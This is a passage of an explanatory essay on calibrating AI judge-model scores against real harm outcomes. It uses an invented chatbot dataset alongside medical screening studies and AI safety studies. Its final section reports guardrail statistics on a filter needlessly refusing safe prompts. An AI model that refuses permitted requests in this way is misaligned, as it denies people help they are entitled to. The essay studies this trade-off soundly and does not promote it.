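For scores of 7 and 8, p is 0.02 and n is 800, which gives an interval of 1.2% to 3.2% for the true rate. With only 16 harms, the upper end is more than twice the lower end. Even so, none of the four intervals overlap, so the team can be fairly confident that higher scores go with more harm.

The harm rate rises by a factor of three to five from each row to the next, with no distinct change at 7, so the data don't identify a score where harm begins. The data can still be used to calculate the sensitivity and specificity of each cutoff. A cutoff of 7 flags 1,000 conversations. Harm follows 36 of them, out of 66 harms in total, so the sensitivity is 36/66, or 55%. Of the 9,934 conversations without harm, 8,970 score below 7, so the specificity is 90%. The same calculation applies to the other two cutoffs.

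| Cutoff | Flagged | Harms among them, of 66 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags followed by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 54 | 82% | 60% | 1.4% |
| 7 | 1,000 | 36 | 55% | 90% | 3.6% |
| 9 | 200 | 20 | 30% | 98% | 10% |

Which of these is best depends on the costs of missed harms and false alarms.

Each row is also a point on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the trade-off between sensitivity, on the vertical axis, and the false positive rate (one minus the specificity), on the horizontal axis. A cutoff that flags nothing sits in the bottom left corner, and one that flags everything sits in the top right. A cutoff of 9 gives a sensitivity of 30% and a false positive rate of 2%. Lowering it to 7 gives 55% and 10%, and lowering it to 4 gives 82% and 40%. A useless score would follow the diagonal, because lowering its cutoff would raise the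 false positive rate as fast as the sensitivity.

The slope of each stretch is the likelihood ratio of the scores in it. The first stretch, for scores of 9 and 10, rises 30 points over a horizontal distance of 1.8 points, a ratio of about 17. The stretch for scores from 4 to 6 rises 27 points over a horizontal distance of 30, a ratio of 0.9, so a score in that range barely changes the team's estimate of the risk.

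Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.79. Lin used AUC to compare raters of depression. If harm were ten times rarer at every score, the AUC would hardly change, but harm would follow only about 0.4% of the flags at a cutoff of 7.

As with the psychiatrists' labels, a small sample of low-scoring conversations makes the sensitivity estimate uncertain. If the team followed up only 600 of the 6,000 conversations that scored 1 to 3, finding a single injury among them would lower the estimated sensitivity of a cutoff of 7 from 67% to 56%.

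The last step is to test the table on fresh conversations, preferably from a later month. The team should check whether higher scores still go with more harm and whether the rates in the table still hold. If 500 new conversations score 9 or 10, the table's 10% rate predicts about 50 harms. If only 20 occur, the score may still rank conversations correctly, but any decision that relied on the 10% rate should be reviewed.

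### How the sample changes the result

If the invented team had followed up only its 1,000 flagged conversations, it would have found 36 harms and missed the other 30. The AUC would also have fallen from 0.79 to 0.68, even with the same judge and users, because leaving out the low scores removes the easy cases and the remaining conversations are fairly alike.

The same effect appears in a real study of ADHD. For *ADHD in DSM-5* (2014), Matte, Anselmi and colleagues had psychologists interview 4,000 people aged 18 and 19 in Pelotas, Brazil. Everyone answered six screening questions. The 1,329 people who gave at least two positive answers then went through all 18 symptoms and rated how much impairment they caused. The researchers counted moderate or severe impairment as the outcome and looked for the symptom count that best predicted it.

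| Symptoms counted | People included | AUC | Best cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Positive screens plus people with no positive answers | 0.860 | 4 of 9 | 88% | 71% |
| Inattention | Positive screens only | 0.658 | 5 of 9 | 73% | 50% |
| Hyperactivity and impulsivity | Positive screens plus people with no positive answers | 0.819 | 1 of 9 | 96% | 61% |
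| Hyperactivity and impulsivity | Positive screens only | 0.588 | 4 of 9 | 54% | 61% |

Counting symptoms of inattention looks like a good way to identify impaired people in the first row, but a mediocre one in the second. For hyperactivity, changing the sample raises the best cutoff from one symptom to four.

The larger sample isn't quite the whole population either. It omits 1,833 people who gave exactly one positive answer, because the researchers could not infer their other symptoms. It includes 838 people who gave none, on the assumption that they had none of the other twelve symptoms. Those people never answered the question about impairment, so they must have been counted as unimpaired. The AUC of 0.860 is therefore partly due to comparing people who have symptoms with people assumed to have none. Matte and colleagues consider the lower figures closer to clinical reality, where a doctor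 has to distinguish real cases from people with a few symptoms.

Both AUCs are correct, but a team has to use the one that fits its decision. If the invented judge will score every conversation, the team needs the AUC from the full range. If it will only sort conversations that a keyword filter has already picked out, that AUC will overstate how well the judge works.

In the Brazilian data, 23.7% of the young people had five or more symptoms in either group. Only 15.1% also had at least moderate impairment, so more than a third of those who met the symptom count reported mild impairment or none.

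#### A cutoff from another disease

The sample also matters when a cutoff is used for a different population. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually paralyses people and often changes their behaviour. Doctors can measure these changes with the Frontal Behavioural Inventory, on which a caregiver rates 24 items from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 72. The usual cutoff of 25 comes from patients with a form of dementia that changes behaviour much more severely. Researchers applied it to ALS patients without checking it.

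Iazzolino, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Recalibration of the Frontal Behavioural Inventory Cut-Off for Behavioural Screening*, finally did so with 345 patients from a centre in Turin. They counted 85 patients as impaired because at least two of three other instruments gave abnormal results. The inventory's score worked well, with an AUC of 0.855, but its cutoff did not.

| Cutoff | Impaired patients flagged, of 85 | Unimpaired patients flagged, of 260 |
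|---|---|---|
| 9 | 74 | 68 |
| 15 | 56 | 25 |
| 25 | 19 | 6 |

The old cutoff missed nearly four out of five impaired patients. A patient who scores 25 has an estimated probability of impairment above 75%, compared with 20% for a patient who scores 9, so someone who only wanted to find near-certain cases could still use the old cutoff. But doctors were using it to screen, and it was far too high for that.

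The researchers proposed a cutoff of 9, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. It was the best cutoff in each of five rounds of testing on patients left out of the calculation. But resampling the patients gave an interval from 8 to 15, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain. All the patients came from one centre, and Iazzolino and colleagues want a test on new patients elsewhere before anyone replaces the old cutoff.

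The researchers also checked whether the inventory was measuring disability instead of apathy, since a patient who can't move or speak can seem apathetic. They split the patients by how disabled they were and found that 9 was the best cutoff in both groups. The invented team could similarly find the best cutoff for long and short conversations separately, in case its judge gives conversations high scores just for being long.

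### Outcomes that contain the score

A calibration study can look excellent because the score and the outcome come from the same information, a problem psychologists call criterion contamination. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured how large the effect can be.

Researchers recruited 110 people at a university, and each gave two interviews. In one, an interviewer asked ten questions based on the diagnostic criteria for depression, and the answers produced a depression score. In the other, the interviewer asked about the person's life, including work, relationships, health and plans. The researchers then had language models estimate the depression score from one transcript or the other. They call it a "mirror" evaluation when the model reads the same interview that produced the score.

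As an independent check, everyone also filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. These are the correlations for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Transcript the model read | Correlation with the interview's depression score | Correlation with the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic interview | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Life history | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The 0.90 overstates how well the model detects depression, because the model had read people's answers to the questions that determined the score. It was mostly repeating an interviewer's work. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers compared the estimates with the PHQ-9. The interview's depression score correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58, so there was little room to do better. The life history interview also asked about sleep and eating, which are symptoms of depression, but removing either symptom from the analysis barely changed the result.

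Li and colleagues conclude that a mirror evaluation tests reliability, meaning whether the model agrees with another rater of the same material. Comparing the invented judge with psychiatrists who rate the same transcripts also tests reliability.

Contamination can be partial. In the ADHD study, the same person reported the symptoms and then, at the end of the same set of questions, the impairment they caused, so someone in a gloomy mood might exaggerate both. The ALS researchers faced a similar problem because their three comparison instruments, like the inventory, relied on caregivers, and an exhausted caregiver may give bad ratings on every form. They therefore repeated the analysis using the treating clinicians' classification. The best cutoff was 10 and the AUC was 0.83, which is close to the main result and makes contamination a less likely explanation for it.

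A study of Parkinson's disease shows how hard it can be to avoid this circularity. Doctors often diagnose mild cognitive impairment when a patient scores a certain distance below average on two or more tests, but they disagree about the distance. Kenney, Ratajska and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping Actuarial Criteria for Parkinson's Disease-Mild Cognitive Impairment onto Data-Driven Cognitive Phenotypes*, applied three common cutoffs to 494 patients. A cutoff of one standard deviation below average classified 40.1% of them as impaired, compared with 21.5% at one and a half and 9.1% at two.

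To choose between these, the researchers had a computer sort the patients into three clusters by their test results. The cutoff of one and a half standard deviations matched the clusters best. They argue that this avoids the circularity of checking a cutoff against doctors' diagnoses, which already depend on some idea of what counts as impaired. That is true, but the clusters came from averages of the same tests that the cutoffs use, so some agreement was inevitable. The agreement also can't show which patients will have trouble living on their own.

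Tracking whether patients later develop dementia would settle which cutoff to use. Kenney and colleagues report that some earlier studies of this kind favour a cutoff of one and a half standard deviations and others favour two. They recommend a larger study that follows patients over time.

Their results also show that accuracy can mislead. For the strictest cutoff, the statistical model classified 90.9% of patients correctly, the highest accuracy of the three cutoffs. It did so by predicting that nobody was impaired, so its sensitivity was zero. The rarer the outcome, the more accurate this strategy is. In the invented table, never flagging anything would be correct for 99.3% of conversations, compared with 90.1% for a cutoff of 7.

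### Studies of what happens to people who use AI

Few AI evaluations have outcome data, but some recent studies measure what people do or how they feel after using a model. The most rigorous of these concerns biology. Language models outperform experts on some tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and many developers worry that a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. A developer might therefore set a capability threshold at the score of an average expert. Whether that threshold makes sense depends on how much a model with that score helps real beginners.

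*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

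Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial couldn't distinguish a large benefit from a large handicap. It would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

Other results pointed to a modest benefit. Among participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. A later pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Tracking these steps is useful because someone who gets stuck at the ninth step is closer to success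 than someone who never starts, but a count of completions includes both as failures.

The trial is especially useful for calibrating a threshold because it assigned access to the models at random, so differences between the groups can't come from keener students choosing to use AI. It also shows that scoring above experts on a test doesn't by itself make a model very useful to a beginner in the lab. A capability threshold based only on such a test would have classified models as dangerous before this trial could detect any clear effect on completed work.

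Calibrating a test score requires outcomes at several scores, but the trial supplies only one data point, so it would have to be repeated with weaker and stronger models. Participants could also switch between models from three companies, so the result can't be tied to any one model's score. The models date from mid-2025, and the trial can't show what newer ones would do. The outcome it measured was finishing a laboratory task, which is several steps away from hurting anyone.

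#### Chatbots and wellbeing

The invented team's question is closer to research on AI companions, chatbots that people use for company and emotional support. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they did so for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves.

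None of these measures at the start was directly associated with wellbeing a year later, once the researchers controlled for wellbeing at the start and chatbot use at the end. There were indirect associations, because people who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to use them heavily later, and heavier use later went with lower wellbeing. These indirect associations were tiny (−0.02 to −0.03, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two rise in step), so a cutoff on chatbot use would be nearly useless for predicting which person will feel worse.

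The researchers think chatbots may displace time with other people, since heavy users reported spending less time with others, and people who reported less time with others had lower wellbeing. However, they measured later chatbot use, time with others and later wellbeing in the same survey. Someone who became depressed might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern.

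Only 439 people, or 37%, completed the second survey. Dropout is especially misleading when the outcome itself makes people drop out. Of the 200 invented conversations that scored 9 or 10, 20 were followed by harm. If half of the unharmed users but only a quarter of the harmed ones answer a follow-up survey, the team will hear from 90 unharmed and 5 harmed users and estimate the risk at about 5% when it is really 10%. Hospital records would help because they don't depend on users answering a survey.

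Zhang and colleagues also relied on participants' descriptions of their own chatbot use, so their study can't calibrate a score for what the chatbot wrote. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, came closer. In that study, 237 participants donated their chat histories, 464,687 messages in total, and the researchers corrected statistically for the possibility that donors differ from other users. A judge model could score donated conversations like these, and a follow-up a month later could record the outcomes. Combining the two designs would give the invented team most of what it needs.

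### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Teams that can't follow users can still find out how often a failure would occur in ordinary use. Safety benchmarks often contain similar numbers of prompts for each kind of danger, while real users ask about some dangers far more than others. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed the 210 safety benchmarks, propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

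They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark whose prompts have clearly harmful aims, so its designers treat refusal as the correct response. The shares of real queries come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. These inputs give the following results.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Answered requests per million queries |
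|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The last two rows differ from Yu and colleagues' table, in which violence has the higher frequency. Those two printed values don't follow from the formula. Their appendix describes sexual content as the more frequent exposure, which agrees with the recalculation, but it mentions a tenfold difference, while the recalculated gap is about sixfold.

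The refusal rates range only from 81% to 98%, but the resulting frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. A cutoff requiring 90% refusal in every category would treat failures on self-harm and sexual content as equally common in practice, which they aren't.

The formula estimates exposure, not harm. It assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts, but much of the sexual content in real conversations may be milder than anything in the benchmark. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is not a representative sample of users. A team would also have to consider severity, since eleven answers about self-harm might easily matter more than 9,000 erotic stories.

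A pass mark for a model also can't limit total harm without some estimate of how many people will use it. In a demonstration about American teenagers and suicide attempts, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet they estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they put its share of teenage users at 59%, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 5. These are rough figures based on assumptions about how often teenagers use chatbots, and the researchers did not measure actual harm.

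### The same answer and different users

The rates in the invented table are averages over all users, but an answer that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to a few. Advice to eat less is fine for many people but not for someone with an eating disorder.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much safety scores depend on information about the user. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. A judge model then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). In one condition the judge had no information about the user, and in the other it had a profile written by a health or finance professional.

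Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5, which counts as safe. With a profile, they scored 5 or 6 for users with few vulnerabilities, but about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, chronic illness and nobody to help them. A pass mark of 4 would accept these answers for an unspecified user and reject them for a highly vulnerable one.

The researchers then tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. They added as many as five facts to each question, either the ones professionals considered most relevant or the ones users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap.

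The study has no outcome data because nobody acted on the advice, and the researchers did not formally validate the judge against human ratings. The judge may simply rate advice more cautiously when the user is described as poor, ill and lonely, whether or not the advice would hurt that person. Kempermann and colleagues call the work exploratory and advise against relying on the exact numbers. A team running a calibration study should record what it can about each user's circumstances, with consent, so that it can estimate the rates separately for different groups.

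### When a score predicts harm without causing it

Recording users' circumstances also helps test premise 5 of the team's argument, that the chatbot's encouragement contributes to the harm. The invented table can't establish this premise, because users who are already very ill could produce the same pattern. Such a user may bring up his delusions constantly, which gives the chatbot more chances to encourage them and raises the score. He may also be more likely to get hurt, whatever the chatbot says. The next table divides the invented data to show how much of the link between score and harm this could explain.

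| Score | All conversations | From users with untreated psychosis | Harms among these users | Rate among these users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 6,000 | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| 4 to 6 | 3,000 | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| 7 to 8 | 800 | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| 9 to 10 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 20% |

All 66 harms occur among the 330 users with untreated psychosis, and the rate of harm among them is one in five at every score. The overall rate still rises from 0.2% to 10%, because these users account for 1% of the conversations in the first row and half of those in the last. The AUC is still 0.79. A team without the last three columns would see the same results as before and might conclude that the chatbot was injuring people.

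Even in this extreme case, the score would be useful. Half of the users with a score of 9 or 10 have untreated psychosis, so phoning them to offer help would be sensible, and prediction is enough to justify that decision. But retraining the chatbot so that those conversations score 3 would prevent no injuries, and the team would lose its best way of finding ill users.

If the chatbot did contribute, the rate in the last column would normally rise with the score. The team can check for this rise among users who were similarly ill before their conversations. A rise would be weaker evidence than it seems, because "untreated psychosis" covers many degrees of illness, and the most severely ill users in that group could have both the highest scores and the most injuries.

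A randomised trial would deal with such differences, as it did in the biology study. The team could keep half of its users on the current version and give the other half a version that questions delusional beliefs, so no users would have to be exposed to a chatbot that the team believes is more harmful than the current one. With harm following 0.66% of conversations, a trial with about 7,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

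The trial would test the score as well as the chatbot. If the new version lowered both scores and injuries, the team would have good evidence that encouraging delusions does harm. If only the scores fell, the team could no longer treat a lower score as a safety improvement, however well the score had predicted harm before.

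## Choosing the cut from the costs of error

A team that knows how often harm follows each score still has to decide how much risk justifies acting. That depends on what the team does with a flagged conversation and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a psychiatrist only reads the transcript, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If the company suspends the user's account, a false alarm takes a service away from someone who was in no danger, so the team should require a higher risk before acting. Doctors reason the same way, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. They may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

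Suppose the hypothetical team phones the user after every flag and offers help. A false alarm is then a call to someone who would have been fine without it, which takes staff time and may frighten or insult the user. A miss is a harm that a call would have prevented.

### The break-even risk

Let p be the probability that harm follows a conversation if nobody phones. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

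1. Phoning is a mistake only if no harm was coming, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
2. Not phoning is a mistake only if harm was coming, so its expected cost is p × M.
3. Phoning is cheaper when p × M > (1 − p) × F.
4. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F.

Dividing by F + M gives the rule:

act when p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, at which acting and not acting have the same expected loss. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even risk is 1/21, or 4.8%. Only this ratio matters, so the team doesn't have to put a price on an injury.

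The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine in 1975. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) sets it out with four costs, one for each combination of treating or not treating a person who is or isn't ill. The cost of a miss is the cost of leaving an ill person untreated minus the cost of treating that person.

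The simple version assumes that acting prevents the harm. If a phone call prevents only half of the injuries, phoning does about half as much good, and a ratio of 200 to 1 becomes roughly 100 to 1. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only for patients whose risk is above 10%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, it would be worth taking above 5%.

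### Three cost ratios, three cutoffs

The next table applies the rule to the 10,000 invented conversations, 66 of which were followed by harm. Each false alarm costs 1 unit, and each miss costs 20, 50 or 200 units.

| Cutoff | False alarms | Misses | Total cost at 20 to 1 | Total cost at 50 to 1 | Total cost at 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone nobody | 0 | 66 | 1,320 | 3,300 | 13,200 |
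| 9 | 180 | 46 | **1,100** | 2,480 | 9,380 |
| 7 | 964 | 30 | 1,564 | **2,464** | 6,964 |
| 4 | 3,946 | 12 | 4,186 | 4,546 | **6,346** |
| Phone everybody | 9,934 | 0 | 9,934 | 9,934 | 9,934 |

The best cutoff is 9 at a ratio of 20 to 1, 7 at 50 to 1, and 4 at 200 to 1. The break-even risks at these ratios are 4.8%, 2.0% and 0.5%, and each cutoff flags exactly the groups of scores whose rate of harm is above the break-even risk. At 20 to 1, a cutoff of 7 is worse than having no judge model, because the extra phone calls cost more than the harms they prevent.

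A team choosing a cutoff should compare the break-even risk with the risk in the conversations that a lower cutoff would add, not with the average risk of all flagged conversations. At a ratio of 30 to 1, the break-even risk is 3.2%. Harm follows only 2% of the conversations that score 7 or 8, so the team should not flag those and should use a cutoff of 9. The average can easily mislead the team into using a cutoff of 7, because scores of 9 and 10 raise the risk for all conversations that score 7 or more to 3.6%.

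At 50 to 1, cutoffs of 7 and 9 have nearly equal totals, 2,464 and 2,480. If harm had followed 15 of the 800 conversations that scored 7 or 8, instead of 16, the cutoff of 9 would have had the lower total, so the difference is too small for these data to show which cutoff is better.

Nixon and colleagues recommend running the calculation backwards when the costs are hard to quantify. For a given probability of harm, acting is worthwhile only if the cost ratio is above

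(1 − p) / p

One of their examples is a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her when she needed it would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it would be and suggest waiting.

The ratio is 49 for the invented scores of 7 and 8, where p is 2%, and 166 for scores from 4 to 6. A team that flags at 7 is therefore treating a miss as between 49 and 166 times as bad as a false alarm, even if no one has discussed it. The lower figure is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 2% rate corresponds to ratios from about 30 to 80.

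### The valuation inside Youden's index

Many researchers avoid the question of costs by choosing the cutoff with the highest Youden's index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For the invented data, J is 0.42 at a cutoff of 4, 0.45 at 7 and 0.28 at 9, so choosing the cutoff with the highest J gives 7. Although J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, it weights a miss about 150 times as heavily as a false alarm. This is because catching one more of the 66 harms raises J by 1/66, while one more false alarm among the 9,934 harmless conversations lowers it by only 1/9,934.

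Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this hidden ratio equals the number of people without the condition divided by the number with it, so it changes with the population. If harm were ten times rarer at every score, the cutoff would still be 7, but a miss would now count as about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm, even though nobody's opinion of the two mistakes had changed. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist minds missing lung cancer more in women than in men just because fewer women have it.

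Some of the cutoffs described earlier contain such a valuation. The ALS researchers who proposed a cutoff of 9 for the behaviour inventory maximised the same sum in a sample of 85 impaired and 260 unimpaired patients, which implies that missing an impaired patient is about 3 times as bad as flagging an unimpaired one. That ratio may be reasonable for a screening test, but it came from the proportion of impaired patients in the sample.

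Smits still sees a use for the index when a condition is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, because misses are then much worse than false alarms and the index gives misses more weight. Smits also argues that researchers don't need a cutoff for a test in early development and can report the area under the ROC curve instead.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure that makes the cost ratio explicit. Net benefit counts the cases that a cutoff catches and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them into the same unit:

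net benefit = (harms caught / n) − (false alarms / n) × (F / M)

Here n is the total number of conversations. With a cutoff of 7 and a ratio of 50 to 1, the net benefit is 36/10,000 − (964/10,000) × (1/50), or about 0.0017. This is equivalent to catching 17 harms in 10,000 conversations with no false alarms. A cutoff of 4 has a net benefit of −0.0025, which is worse than the net benefit of zero from phoning nobody.

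Net benefit ranks the cutoffs in the same order as total cost. Its advantage is that researchers can plot it across a range of break-even risks, so readers who disagree about costs can each find the result for their own break-even risk. In Vickers and colleagues' main example, a hypothetical prostate cancer study, using a statistical model has a higher net benefit than performing a biopsy on every man unless the break-even risk is below 2% or 3%. They consider a figure that low hard to justify for an invasive and painful procedure, so most doctors could use the model without agreeing on an exact cost ratio.

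The measure also detects a fault that the area under the curve misses. If the invented team's table understated every risk by a factor of ten, the area would stay the same. But at 50 to 1 the team would phone nobody, because even a score of 10 would appear to carry a risk of only 1%.

When two options are nearly tied, Vickers and colleagues advise choosing the one with the higher expected value, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. For example, a person rushing home should take the bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over the one that has averaged 35, without waiting for proof that it's faster. They accept that confidence intervals can help decide whether to do more research. The invented team can therefore pick 7 for now, but should collect more data on scores of 7 and 8 before defending that choice against 9.

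### Fixing a tolerable added risk

A team that can't agree on a cost ratio can instead decide how much added risk it will tolerate and find the matching cutoff in the calibration table. Toxicologists similarly use the benchmark dose, the dose of a substance that raises the risk of a health effect by a chosen amount. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally sets this amount between 1% and 10%.

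The estimated dose is uncertain, so toxicologists calculate a confidence interval and commonly use its lower end. For example, *Appropriateness to set a group health‐based guidance value for fumonisins*, an assessment of toxins that moulds produce in maize, fitted several curves to data on liver damage in male mice and averaged the results to estimate the dose with an extra risk of 10% over the background. It reported both ends of a 90% interval around that dose. When the lower end is used, a small or noisy experiment leads to a stricter limit because it gives a wider interval, so a company can't get a more lenient limit just by testing fewer mice.

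In the invented table, the background could be the 0.2% rate of harm after scores of 1 to 3. If the team tolerates 0.5 percentage points of added risk, the limit is 0.7%. Scores of 4 to 6 have a rate of 0.6%, which is below the limit, so the cutoff would be 7. But the 95% interval for that rate extends to 0.9%. A team that follows the toxicologists' cautious practice would compare the upper end of the interval with the limit and set the cutoff at 4.

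This method still depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Acting whenever the risk exceeds 0.7% makes sense only if a miss is about 142 times as bad as a false alarm. The toxicologists' 10% is also a default, and it doesn't mean that poisoning one person in ten is acceptable. Regulators normally divide the resulting dose by safety factors to get a limit for people.

A score also differs from a dose of a toxin. Giving a mouse a smaller dose reduces the damage, but lowering a conversation's score may not prevent any harm, as in the example of the users with untreated psychosis.

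### Two cutoffs with a review zone

A single cutoff forces a yes-or-no decision even in doubtful cases. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) proposes two cutoffs on the probability of disease for doctors who can order a further test. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower cutoff, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between and act on the result.

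A screening study at a Canadian stroke clinic shows how the choice of cutoff affects errors. In *The “DOC” screen*, Swartz, Cayley and colleagues (2017) asked patients two questions about depression and gave each patient a total score from 0 to 6. They compared the scores of 421 patients with the results of a structured diagnostic interview, which found depression in 86 of them.

| Design | Score | Patients | With depression |
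|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 2 to 6 (high risk) | 106 | 66 |
| One cutoff | 0 or 1 (low risk) | 315 | 20 |
| Two cutoffs | 4 to 6 (high risk) | 42 | 38 |
| Two cutoffs | 1 to 3 (further assessment) | 131 | 41 |
| Two cutoffs | 0 (low risk) | 248 | 7 |

With one cutoff, the screen misses 20 depressed patients and wrongly flags 40 others. With two cutoffs, it misses 7 and wrongly flags 4, but 131 patients, nearly a third, need further assessment. Swartz and colleagues chose the cutoffs using the same patients, so the results probably look somewhat better than they would in new patients. The interviewers also sometimes knew the screening scores.

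The design is much less useful when the score is weak. In a screen for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, 83% of the 88 patients fell into the inconclusive middle zone. Adding age, sex and body mass index reduced that share to 41%.

A review zone, in which a person checks borderline cases, is worth having only if the reviewer can detect signs of risk that the score doesn't capture. The invented team could phone everyone who scores 9 or 10 and have a psychiatrist read the 800 conversations that score 7 or 8. Suppose a missed case costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, and reading a conversation costs a tenth as much as a false alarm. If the psychiatrist picks out 12 of the 16 users who would come to harm, along with 100 who would not, the total cost falls from 2,464 to 2,060. If she does no better than choosing 100 of the 800 at random, it rises to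 2,558, which is worse than either single cutoff.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

AI developers face the same choice when they put a filter in front of a chatbot. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability that a request is harmful. They put it in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?"

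| Setting | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Safe prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Block at 0.5 or more | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| Block at 0.765 or more | 33 (4.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| Block at 0.9 or more, and check the answer to prompts from 0.3 up to 0.9 | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |

Lowering the single cutoff from 0.765 to 0.5 blocks 16 more harmful prompts and 17 more safe ones. On this set of prompts, 0.5 is the better choice if a harmful answer is more than about 1.06 times (17/16) as bad as a needless refusal.

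Three quarters of the benchmark's prompts are harmful, but real users send a far smaller share of harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same change would stop about 22 harmful requests per million and refuse about 68,000 safe ones, or roughly 3,000 safe requests refused for each harmful one stopped. The real ratio would be lower, because most safe requests don't mention choking anybody and the filter would rarely block them. But a developer still can't take the best cutoff from this benchmark, because the best cutoff depends on how common harmful requests are.

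The results also depend on which harmful prompts are tested. At a cutoff of 0.5, the system answered 2 of the 520 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of blatantly harmful requests, but 15 of the 200 from XSTest, whose unsafe prompts closely resemble safe ones. AdvBench prompts had an average score of 0.98, so moving the cutoff hardly affected them. A team that tested only on AdvBench might conclude that it could raise the cutoff without answering many more harmful prompts.

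The review zone did not clearly help. It originally allowed more harmful answers than a single cutoff of 0.765 with the same share of refusals. After Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned all its cutoffs, it did slightly better than the single cutoff, at 3.9% against 4.6%. When they then chose cutoffs on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the best tiered design used no review. One likely reason is that the reviewer was Jev again, and it was given only the answer, without the question. A person checked the 13 answers this review had blocked and found that 6 were harmless.

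That test also shows that a limit chosen in advance can be exceeded on other prompts. The researchers allowed at most 10% needless refusals when choosing the cutoffs, but the rate on the remaining prompts was 14%. They also counted a prompt as answered whenever the model didn't refuse, even if the answer was harmless. In a sample of 40 such answers to harmful prompts, 6 were safe.

### Who may set the cost ratio

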